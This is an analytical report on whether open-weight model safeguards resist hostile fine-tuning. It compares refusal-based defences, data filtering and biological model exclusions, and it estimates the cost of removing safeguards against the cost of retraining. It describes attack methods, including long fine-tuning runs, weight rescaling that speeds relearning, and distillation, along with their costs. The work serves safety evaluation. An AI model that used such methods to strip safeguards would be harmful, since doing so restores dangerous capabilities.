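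Independent tests matter more here than in many fields because whoever designs a defence usually also designs the attacks in the first paper about it. Tamirisa and colleagues were unusually thorough. They tested their defence against more than two dozen attacks and added new ones whenever an attack broke an early version. Even so, a software bug and a choice of settings made the defence look several times more durable than it was.

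### How other defences compare

TamperBench, the benchmark that Hossain and colleagues used to attack 21 open models in nine ways, allows a fairer comparison of defences because each faces the same attacks. Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the researchers who had designed the defences. TAR was the most effective of these defences, lowering the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers.

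CRL, a defence that tries to disrupt the internal processes behind harmful answers, came second and did not reduce the model's score on that test. It offered some protection when the fine-tuning data was harmless, but almost none against deliberate attacks, with a worst score of 0.87. The remaining three defences, including ReFAT, the other method the position paper cites, brought no clear improvement.

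Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences on three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With four other defences, harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected score on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison. The last two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' scores for knowledge and reasoning from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still became harmful.

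This test used each defence's default settings, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned two of them, Booster and a variant of TAR, and attacked again. The full-strength attack still raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 every time. The tuned defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On one model, tuning Booster reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A tuned defence could help a business that adapts a model with data it hasn't checked carefully, but a determined attacker has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

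All these scores measure whether a model will answer harmful requests, not how well a defence hides specialised knowledge, which is what TAR does best.

### Why resistance runs out

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if an attacker keeps training without changing anything else. They first compared the designs of fifteen defences, including TAR and Henderson and colleagues' method, and found that all of them relied on limited assumptions about the attacker. Some keep refusals stable under small changes to the weights. Others scramble the model's representation of harmful material, or train the model against a short simulated attack. The rest are meant to make a model lose its general abilities if it learns to cause harm. After release, nothing stops an attacker from moving the weights outside the range where these protections work.

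They tested six of the fifteen on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over, and they measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks on protected models. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished with harmfulness scores of 0.515 to 0.527, and the unprotected one with 0.528. In most cases, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same time as in the unprotected model.

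Harmfulness rose in all 72 cases, but the smallest increase was only 0.022. The comparison with an unprotected model is more informative, and it allows for exceptions. The defence VAA kept the model Zephyr almost harmless throughout, with a score that never exceeded 0.07, but it also lowered Zephyr's general ability from 0.66 to 0.43 before the attack began. On another model, Qwen3, VAA let harmfulness rise partway, but the attack destroyed much of the model's ability, leaving the attacker with a model of limited use. With the defence Vaccine on Llama-2, however, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.01 to 0.39 and improved general ability.

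Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and did not include TAR among the six. Their longest attack ran for 3,375 steps in batches of eight, so the model went through 27,000 examples, slightly fewer than in a 500-step test of TAR. Their results therefore don't show that TAR would fail in the same way.

They do give a general reason to expect it, which is that the developer has to settle on a defence before release, while the attacker can study that defence and then decide how long to train. Tamirisa and colleagues found that training against longer simulated attacks makes a model resist for longer. But TAR's training involved about 48,000 steps of simulated attacks (750 rounds of 64) and produced reliable resistance only to most attacks of 500 steps. A large developer can easily afford that for a small model, but an attacker can double the length of the attack for much less than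 it costs the developer to prepare for it.

Some attackers can skip fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that simpler forms of tampering succeeded on 16% to 96% of harmful requests to protected models. Without tampering, the rate was usually under 10%.

### What a real advance would have to show

People who work on these defences reply that the field is young and that nobody has yet tried the obvious improvements. Casper and colleagues point out that each method that trains a model against attacks has used only a narrow range of them. Training against a wider range might help models resist new attacks too. Developers could also run this training for much longer, or during pretraining.

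There is some evidence that training against more kinds of attack makes a model more resistant. An early version of TAR did badly against attackers who trained on harmless and hazardous text one after the other. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short attack of this type to the practice set, the hazardous score after the full-length version fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the new practice attack helped against others as well. This doesn't show that a developer can prepare for an attack nobody has thought of, because the researchers had already seen this one succeed.

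The field's youth does not fully explain why its defences fail. Researchers have spent much longer trying to protect image classifiers from pictures subtly altered to fool them, yet Qi and colleagues note that leading conferences still regularly accept defences that slightly different attacks then break. Casper and colleagues themselves acknowledge that training after pretraining may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

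To show convincingly that a defence works, its developers would first state clearly which attacks it covers, as with the safes. People who did not build it would then attack it, knowing how it works, and report their most successful run as well as the average of many. Like Zloczower and colleagues, they would keep training the model well past the point the developers had prepared for, and run the same attack on an unprotected copy. They would measure the model's general ability throughout, since a defence also succeeds if the attack leaves the model too damaged to use. The protected model would also have to remain good enough at harmless work for people to choose it, which TAR's probably isn't.

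The result would also have to include an estimate of what removal costs. If thousands of fine-tuning steps cost only tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues think they may, even the 5,000 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues first reported would have been a small obstacle to anyone who already had the skill and the data. Each step costs more on a larger model, so resisting the same number of steps would be a stronger defence, but training the model against attacks also becomes more expensive, which Tamirisa and colleagues list among the method's unsolved problems. The most useful measure here would be how much computing an adversary saves by starting from the protected model instead of from nothing. Henderson and colleagues defined this measure in 2022 but set it aside. For the defences that outsiders have tested on chat models, the saving still appears to be almost all the computing needed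 for pretraining.

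## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data work better?

Data filtering has withstood fine-tuning better than the safeguards developers add after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test, in which models trained on almost no text about hazardous biology resisted about 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Other defences usually fail within several hundred. But an attacker who already has the right data could do that much fine-tuning for less than $100. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

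Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer against attackers than refusal training does. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to get past the refusals. If the knowledge was never there, the attacker needs material on the subject and more training to add it.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored knowledge that TAR and RepNoise had hidden, but it can't restore knowledge a model never had. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models trained on filtered data on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text.

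### How the filter worked

O'Brien's team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They built a filter with two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms and let through any that contained fewer than two. About 92% of documents passed.
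2. A small language model, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the documents that the program had flagged. It separated hazardous material from ordinary biology and other harmless text.

The word search takes very little computing and clears most of the documents, so relatively few reach the slower second stage. That stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

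The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, between 8% and 9.5% of the total. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same for all but the last 50 billion tokens, the phase when developers add more specialised and higher-quality text. In that phase they used both stages, which cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%. For comparison, the team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without extra training against simulated attacks on the model's internal workings.

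### What the filtered models lost and kept

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, when blind guessing should score 25%, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates how likely each answer is without seeing the other options.

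The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

Next, the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents that had supplied the list of terms. The team went through the documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens, in four separate runs. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as those with circuit breaking. They did worse in only one comparison, when the attacker disturbed the model's internal signals instead of its weights and tested it with multiple-choice questions. That attack failed on the harder version of the test, so the team suspects that it taught the models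 to exploit the test's format.

Combining the two defences improved resistance to some attacks. The team also tried to teach the models false biology by rewriting the hazardous documents to contain errors and adding them to the training data. This did not improve resistance and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology helped them recognise what a correct answer looks like.

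These models were small, and weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version could answer half the WMDP-Bio questions, then used the rest of their computing budget for more filtering experiments. It is unknown whether the results would carry over to a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

### Is 10,000 steps enough?

O'Brien and colleagues write that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning "is not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, and the extra steps cost very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. One of the four attack runs would have taken about ten hours on a leading chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards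 cost more, but GLM-5.3 is a vastly larger model, so comparing the two costs doesn't show which safeguard is stronger.

O'Brien and colleagues think data is the more serious obstacle. For their attacks, they had a ready-made collection of hazardous documents. The WMDP questions and datasets, which also cover fields other than biology, cost more than $200,000 to build. An attacker starting from nothing might therefore have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and truly dangerous material may be harder to collect than the harmless substitute. O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

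This obstacle will probably shrink, though, because people can share a good dataset, or a model fine-tuned on it, as they already share models with the safeguards removed.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering whole documents can miss dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents and discard papers that are mostly harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. With document filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. With token filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Both methods set larger models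 back more than smaller ones.

Their fine-tuning results make document filtering, the method in *Deep Ignorance*, look less effective. To regain the unfiltered model's performance on medical text, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method also compared with TAR. Replacing the medical tokens with a blank marker raised this to 13 times as many.

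In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the discarded documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one backward step on medical documents, changing the weights so that the model predicted them worse. At about a billion parameters, a model with document filtering alone caught up with the unfiltered model after training on 0.1 million tokens of medical papers. A model that also had the backward steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, and its general performance barely suffered. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it seems to grow with size.

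Even 2 million tokens is far less than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict the wording of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, and a model can pick up the style of such papers quickly. The ability to answer questions took longer to recover. When they kept training well past the point where the model matched the unfiltered one at predicting wording, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

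### Looking the answer up

A model can use information it didn't learn in training if someone gives it that information later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract to hand. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. But when the team fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract, every defence failed.

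This is a serious weakness now that so many people use models as agents that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that if a search would turn up the dangerous information, a person could run that search without the model, so the model adds little. That works for a single fact but is less convincing for an agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers, which would take a novice months. However, the test only required models to read an answer off a page. It didn't measure whether they could plan a difficult project from papers they had just found, and a model with no grounding in the field may be much worse at that.

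### Which dangers filtering suits

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering. It has not worked well for narrower scientific topics, or for attitudes such as a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise facts than for attitudes because the facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and remove. A model can pick up an attitude from all sorts of ordinary text. O'Brien's team tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Earlier researchers had found that such filtering can even make a model easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs to see some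 harmful material in training to recognise it.

A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the others. The model with document filtering did badly, refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

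Filtering can also fail in a field where it should work. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found one version of it ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reason is hard to tell because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to find it.

Hacking may be the hardest dangerous ability to filter out. The experiments by O'Brien, Rathi and Glarou's teams all concern biology or medicine, where a developer can remove a dangerous area and still have a useful model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. A model trained without any material on software flaws would probably write worse software. Filtering may therefore be unable to remove the ability that made GLM-5.3 alarming without unacceptably weakening the model's programming.

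### The October 2026 challenge

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the idea that missing knowledge guarantees slow relearning. A model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it quickly. Their simplest example is a model with a single weight, $a$. It receives a number $X$, either 1 or −1, and outputs $aX$, which should equal $X$. When $a = 0$, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the right answer, yet one training step can move $a$ to 1 and make every answer correct.

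Their main argument concerns parameterization, which means the particular set of numbers a developer uses to represent a model. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose that part of a model multiplies two weights, $a$ and $b$. If $a$ becomes eight times larger and $b$ eight times smaller, the product stays the same, and so does every answer the model gives. But fine-tuning changes each weight separately, in proportion to the size of the other one. One small step therefore changes the product by roughly

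$$\eta\, g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ measures how strongly the training example pushes on the product. With $a = b = 1$, the bracket equals 2. With $a = 8$ and $b = 1/8$, it is just over 64, so the product moves about 32 times as fast.

Language models contain many pairs like this in the part that decides which earlier words matter for the next one. An attacker can rescale all of them in a single pass, with no data or training. Rosati and colleagues did this to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the strong-filter model (SF) and the unfiltered model (UF). They multiplied one side of each pair by a number $\alpha$ and divided the other side by it, then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps. These are the averages over three runs:

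| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF, unchanged | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| SF, unchanged | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| SF, $\alpha = 8$ | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| UF, $\alpha = 1/24$ | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the model is parameterized, and that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

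The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on scientific text and tested them with questions. Rosati and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 1,173 of the benchmark's own multiple-choice questions and tested on another 100. They also used the full benchmark, including the questions O'Brien's team dropped because models could guess the answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so the models may have partly learned how to guess.

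On the new questions, the rescaled SF model was still six points behind the unchanged UF model, though with only 100 questions this gap could be due to chance. The comparison also favours SF, because Rosati and colleagues sped up the SF model but did not try to speed up the UF model. If both had received the most effective rescaling, the original gap might have reappeared. All four versions also had the same learning rate, and an attacker who tuned it might have got some of the benefit without rescaling.

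Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues claim only that their result limits what developers can guarantee, not that filtering is useless. This more modest claim holds up well. The 10,000-step figure describes how the *Deep Ignorance* models fared against the attacks O'Brien's team tried, and a cleverer attack could be faster. O'Brien and colleagues say much the same about their own tests. To guarantee more, a developer would need to show that learning stays slow however an attacker rescales the weights. Measuring how little the model knows at release can't show that.

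### Biological models trained without viruses

Some developers already rely on filtering for models that read genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out viral sequences and other sequences linked to listed pathogens and toxins.

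Fine-tuning has given Evo 2 some of the abilities it lacked. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. It became much better at predicting those genomes, but on 12 viruses it hadn't seen, it was not significantly better than a control version trained on viruses that infect bacteria. It also gained a weak ability to identify which mutations help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, scoring 0.59 where guessing scores 0.5. An existing tool built for that purpose scores 0.8, so anyone interested in the task would have had little reason to use Evo 2.

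Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that how well further training restores excluded knowledge depends on how closely the new data is related to the target. After 50 steps of training on related species, which took less than an hour on one chip, Evo 2 predicted an unseen virus species about as well as the harmless sequences it had originally trained on. With a more distant group of viruses, it improved by about a fifth after 1,000 steps in one case and not noticeably after 2,000 in another. Even before any fine-tuning, the released model's internal signals held some information about the effects of viral mutations, so excluding the viruses had kept out less knowledge than the model's outputs suggested.

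The skill needed to undo an exclusion is falling too. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to partly undo Evo 2's exclusion in a weekend, for about $760. They judge the actual risk from the result to be low.

These studies can't show how much the exclusion reduced Evo 2's abilities, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins widened with size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting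 the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one chip and cost under $80. Recovery cost at least three times as much for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 650-million-parameter one, so filtering might become a real obstacle in much larger models. But each model had only one training run, so the trend is uncertain.

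The $80 doesn't include finding the data, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. This removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on for language models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data or the models, as well as filtering. Their results somewhat support controlling data, since leaving out particular virus families mainly hurt performance on those families, and the models couldn't easily make up the loss using data on others. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. And access controls could protect only data that scientists have yet to release.

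## What would it cost to train an equivalent model from scratch?

Renting the chips to train a small language model like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $43,000, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost of retraining sets the upper limit on tamper resistance, since nobody would pay more than that to remove a safeguard. Existing defences fall far short of this limit. The longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used less than half a percent of the computing needed to retrain them.

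### Why there is a ceiling

An adversary who can't find an unguarded model of the same quality will take the cheaper of the two remaining routes:

$$C_{\text{adversary}} = \min\big(C_{\text{removal}},\; C_{\text{retraining}}\big)$$

A better safeguard raises only the removal cost.

People who build these defences accept this limit. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, trained an image generator to spoil any edit of a picture that an artist had marked with an invisible pattern. Their best version kept most of its protection through 20 rounds of hostile fine-tuning, while a simpler version lost it after one. But they don't try to stop an attacker from training a replacement on the model's outputs, because "no weight-level defense can withstand it in principle". Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, also don't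 try to stop anyone with the budget to train from scratch or copy the model this way.

Safeguards can be useful despite the ceiling. For a leading model, the "anyone" in the second premise of the futility argument is limited to the few organisations that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. If a safeguard on such a model reached the ceiling, almost nobody else could get round it by training an equivalent, but a safeguard that did so on a model that costs $43,000 to train would stop far fewer people. The essay that compares tamper resistance to clock design therefore recommends concentrating on big models, unless there is reason to think nobody would bother to attack the small ones.

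### Removal and retraining compared

A simple formula gives the computing needed to train a language model:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to compute how to change the weights. Fine-tuning all the weights takes the same number of operations per token, so the formula also applies to fine-tuning.

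Here is the comparison for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* and the longest attacks on them:

| | Tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 chip | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 300 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 | $23 |
| Full pretraining | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,632 | $42,800 |

Pretraining took about 1,800 times as much computing as the attack. Both rows have the same number of parameters, so that figure is the ratio of their token counts.

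The 15,632 chip-hours for pretraining come from O'Brien and colleagues, who used 128 chips for about five days. Their run took 3.1 × 10²² operations, more than the formula gives, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. The attack's 8.5 hours assumes the same efficiency. The rental price of $2.74 an hour is the rate for completed rentals in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the median advertised price of $3.53, pretraining would cost about $55,000.

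Real attacks are less efficient than this. O'Brien's team reports using two H200s, a newer chip, for about 17 hours, but doesn't make clear whether that covers one attack or all four. H200s rented for $4.56 an hour in September, according to a Korean report on chip prices, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At that rate, the two chips would cost about $155. Even if that covered only one attack, retraining would cost nearly 300 times as much.

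These figures don't show exactly how far the defence is from the ceiling. O'Brien's team tried at most 300 million tokens, and fully recovering the missing knowledge might take more. It might also take less, since Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling the weights beforehand made one of these models learn faster.

Removing defences added after pretraining takes an even smaller fraction of the compute needed to train a new model. In Rosati and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a defence called TAR kept the score on hazardous biology near 30% for about 500 training steps at the lowest learning rate they tried. The score passed 60% after about 126 steps at five times that rate, and after about 66 steps at ten times. An attacker can choose the learning rate, so the lowest step count is the relevant one.

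The same paper proves that, for a broad class of defences that slow down fine-tuning, including the researchers' own, an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast learning. The computing this takes grows only in proportion to the model's size. The computing needed to train a model from scratch usually grows faster, because developers train larger models on more data. If data grows in step with parameters, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computing to train. As models grow, defeating these defences would therefore take a smaller and smaller fraction of the computing needed to train an equivalent model from scratch.

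### How quickly the ceiling is falling

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, for about $43,000. That sum now pays for the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the table. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in January 2026 trained a model that did slightly better than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Training took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. The cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

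Part of the fall came from cheaper computing and part from algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that reach the same performance with less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of algorithmic progress. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. The third estimate, about threefold, is based on what companies charge to use their models, so it is less direct evidence about training.

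Estimates of the yearly fall in computing are much higher for matching a level that somebody else has already reached. The December 2025 essay *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts that fall at about 60-fold. One reader replied that some of the essay's data pointed to a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given test score, which seemed reasonable or slightly high. The reader thought this overstated real progress in catching up, but that threefold was too low. Catching up is the right comparison here because an adversary who retrains a model is trying to match one that already exists.

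The rate matters enormously. Evo 2, the genome model, cost about $10 million to train. At these rates, an equivalent would fall to the following prices:

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years to reach $100,000 | Years to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cheaper hardware alone | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 2.5-fold | GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 4.2-fold | Hardware and a threefold gain from better methods | 3.2 | 4.8 |
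| 60-fold | High estimate for catching up | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The clock essay uses the first and third rates, both based on Epoch AI's work. It warns that algorithmic progress may come in jumps, which would make a smooth projection unreliable. The GPT-2 figure has the advantage of being the price of training an actual model, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and many people have spent years optimising its training.

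Even the slowest rate may be too fast for the next few years, because chips haven't been getting cheaper to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents earlier in 2026, and 정 reported a 22% rise in the month to early September, apparently because companies couldn't get enough of the newer chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks advertised prices, the median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, and the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Training the same model on the same chips therefore didn't get cheaper, though the price of each operation may still have fallen because newer chips do more work in an hour.

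### Does a larger model come closer to the ceiling?

The $43,000 model was small. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 400 times as much computing, which would cost about $17 million at the same price and efficiency. Many of the largest open models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those enter the formula, so a model with a trillion parameters in total might cost no more than this. Bengio and colleagues' figure of hundreds of millions of dollars is for developing a leading model, which takes many experiments besides the final training run.

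An attack using 300 million tokens on the $17 million model would cost about $340. That is 15 times the cost of attacking the smaller model, but retraining would cost 400 times as much, so the attack would cost a smaller fraction of what retraining does. That fraction would rise only if attackers needed many more tokens to undo a safeguard in a larger model.

Whether they would is the question on which the clock essay thinks the whole strategy turns. It assumes that removal cost follows a power law:

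$$C(N) = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

$C(N)$ is the removal cost for a model with $N$ parameters, and $C_0$ is the known cost for a model with $N_0$. If larger models take the same number of fine-tuning steps, $k = 1$, because the cost of each step rises in proportion to model size. A higher $k$ means larger models also take more steps.

The essay then asks what $k$ must be to keep removal above $10,000 for three years. Over that time, costs would fall 2.7-fold at the hardware rate and 74-fold at the combined rate, so removal would have to cost about $27,000 or $740,000 today. These are the required values of the exponent, starting from different removal costs for a 7-billion-parameter model:

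| Removal cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, hardware rate | 70 billion, combined rate | 700 billion, hardware rate | 700 billion, combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The essay estimates $200 for *Deep Ignorance*. Starting from that figure, a 70-billion-parameter model at the combined rate would need an exponent of 3.6. An attacker would have to run about 370 times as many steps as on the small model, which seems very unlikely.

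The combined rate is probably too pessimistic for safeguard removal, though. Much algorithmic progress consists of better ways to build and train new models, which don't change the weights of a model that is already public. Attackers will also find better ways to fine-tune old models, but there is no obvious reason to expect these methods to improve threefold a year. The hardware rate therefore seems a better starting point for removal, and the combined rate for retraining. If so, three years of protection requires a model that costs at least $740,000 to train today and a safeguard that costs somewhat more than $27,000 to remove. Many open models meet the first condition, but $27,000 is more than a hundred times the essay's estimate of the removal cost for *Deep Ignorance*.

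There is little evidence on how the cost of removing safeguards grows with model size. Recovery cost rose threefold between Maiwald and colleagues' two largest protein models, which implies an exponent of at least 0.7. That is consistent with attackers needing no extra steps for the larger model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further, but they measured how much ability was missing rather than the cost of restoring it.

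There are also reasons to expect the opposite trend. Larger models learn more from each example, so an attacker may need fewer. Larger models are also better at working out missing knowledge from related material the developer left in.

### What computing power doesn't buy

The cost of renting chips leaves out much of what it takes to train a model. O'Brien's team had a $476,000 compute contract for all its pretraining runs, about eleven times the cost of one run. The contract paid for several models and variants, not all of which an adversary who wanted one model would need. But few people get a training run right on the first attempt, and failed runs also cost money.

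Pretraining also requires access to many linked chips at once. Two rented H200s are enough to fine-tune a small model, while the pretraining run used 128 linked H100s for five days. During a shortage, a customer who wants that many at once may have to sign a contract or wait. O'Brien and colleagues thank the company that supplied their cluster for its help with hardware problems. An adversary who hoped to go unnoticed might avoid asking for such help.

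The cost of the necessary expertise is harder to estimate. For a small model, much of the method is public. O'Brien's team used an existing model design, freely available training software and a public collection of web text, and then published its own code. Matching a leading model would take far more expertise, because its developer may have spent months working out details it never published.

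Training from scratch can be easier than fine-tuning because it can use ordinary, unfiltered text, whereas fine-tuning requires a collection of hazardous documents that might cost tens of thousands of dollars. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model learned about hazardous biology from public web pages and scientific papers that nobody had selected for their hazardous content.

If the collection costs that much, the total cost of removal for this model is already close to the $43,000 ceiling, so making the fine-tuning more expensive would gain little. This applies only to a model that is cheap to train and an attacker who has to build the collection alone. For a $17 million model, a $50,000 collection would still be a small fraction of the retraining cost.

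### Copying a model and updating an old one

Distillation is one way to get a replacement model for less than the cost of training from scratch. An adversary trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student has its own weights, so it doesn't inherit a defence built into the teacher's weights, which is why Kang and colleagues consider distillation impossible to defend against.

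But the student learns only what the teacher's outputs contain. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues distilled a model that had been through unlearning. The student performed like a model trained only on harmless data. Unlearning had hidden the unwanted knowledge in the teacher without removing it, and that knowledge did not pass to the student. An adversary who distils a model protected by TAR would therefore get a student without the resistance to fine-tuning, but would still have to teach it the dangerous subject. Distilling a model that never had the knowledge would gain the adversary even less.

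Distillation doesn't always save money, either. The teacher model performs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, and the student model needs six per parameter to learn from it. If the models are the same size, each token takes a third more computing than in ordinary training. The adversary saves money only if the student learns from far fewer tokens or is much smaller than the teacher. Teacher outputs can be much better training material than average web text, so a large saving is plausible. The reader who thought threefold was too low for catching up pointed out that estimates based on pretraining leave out distillation.

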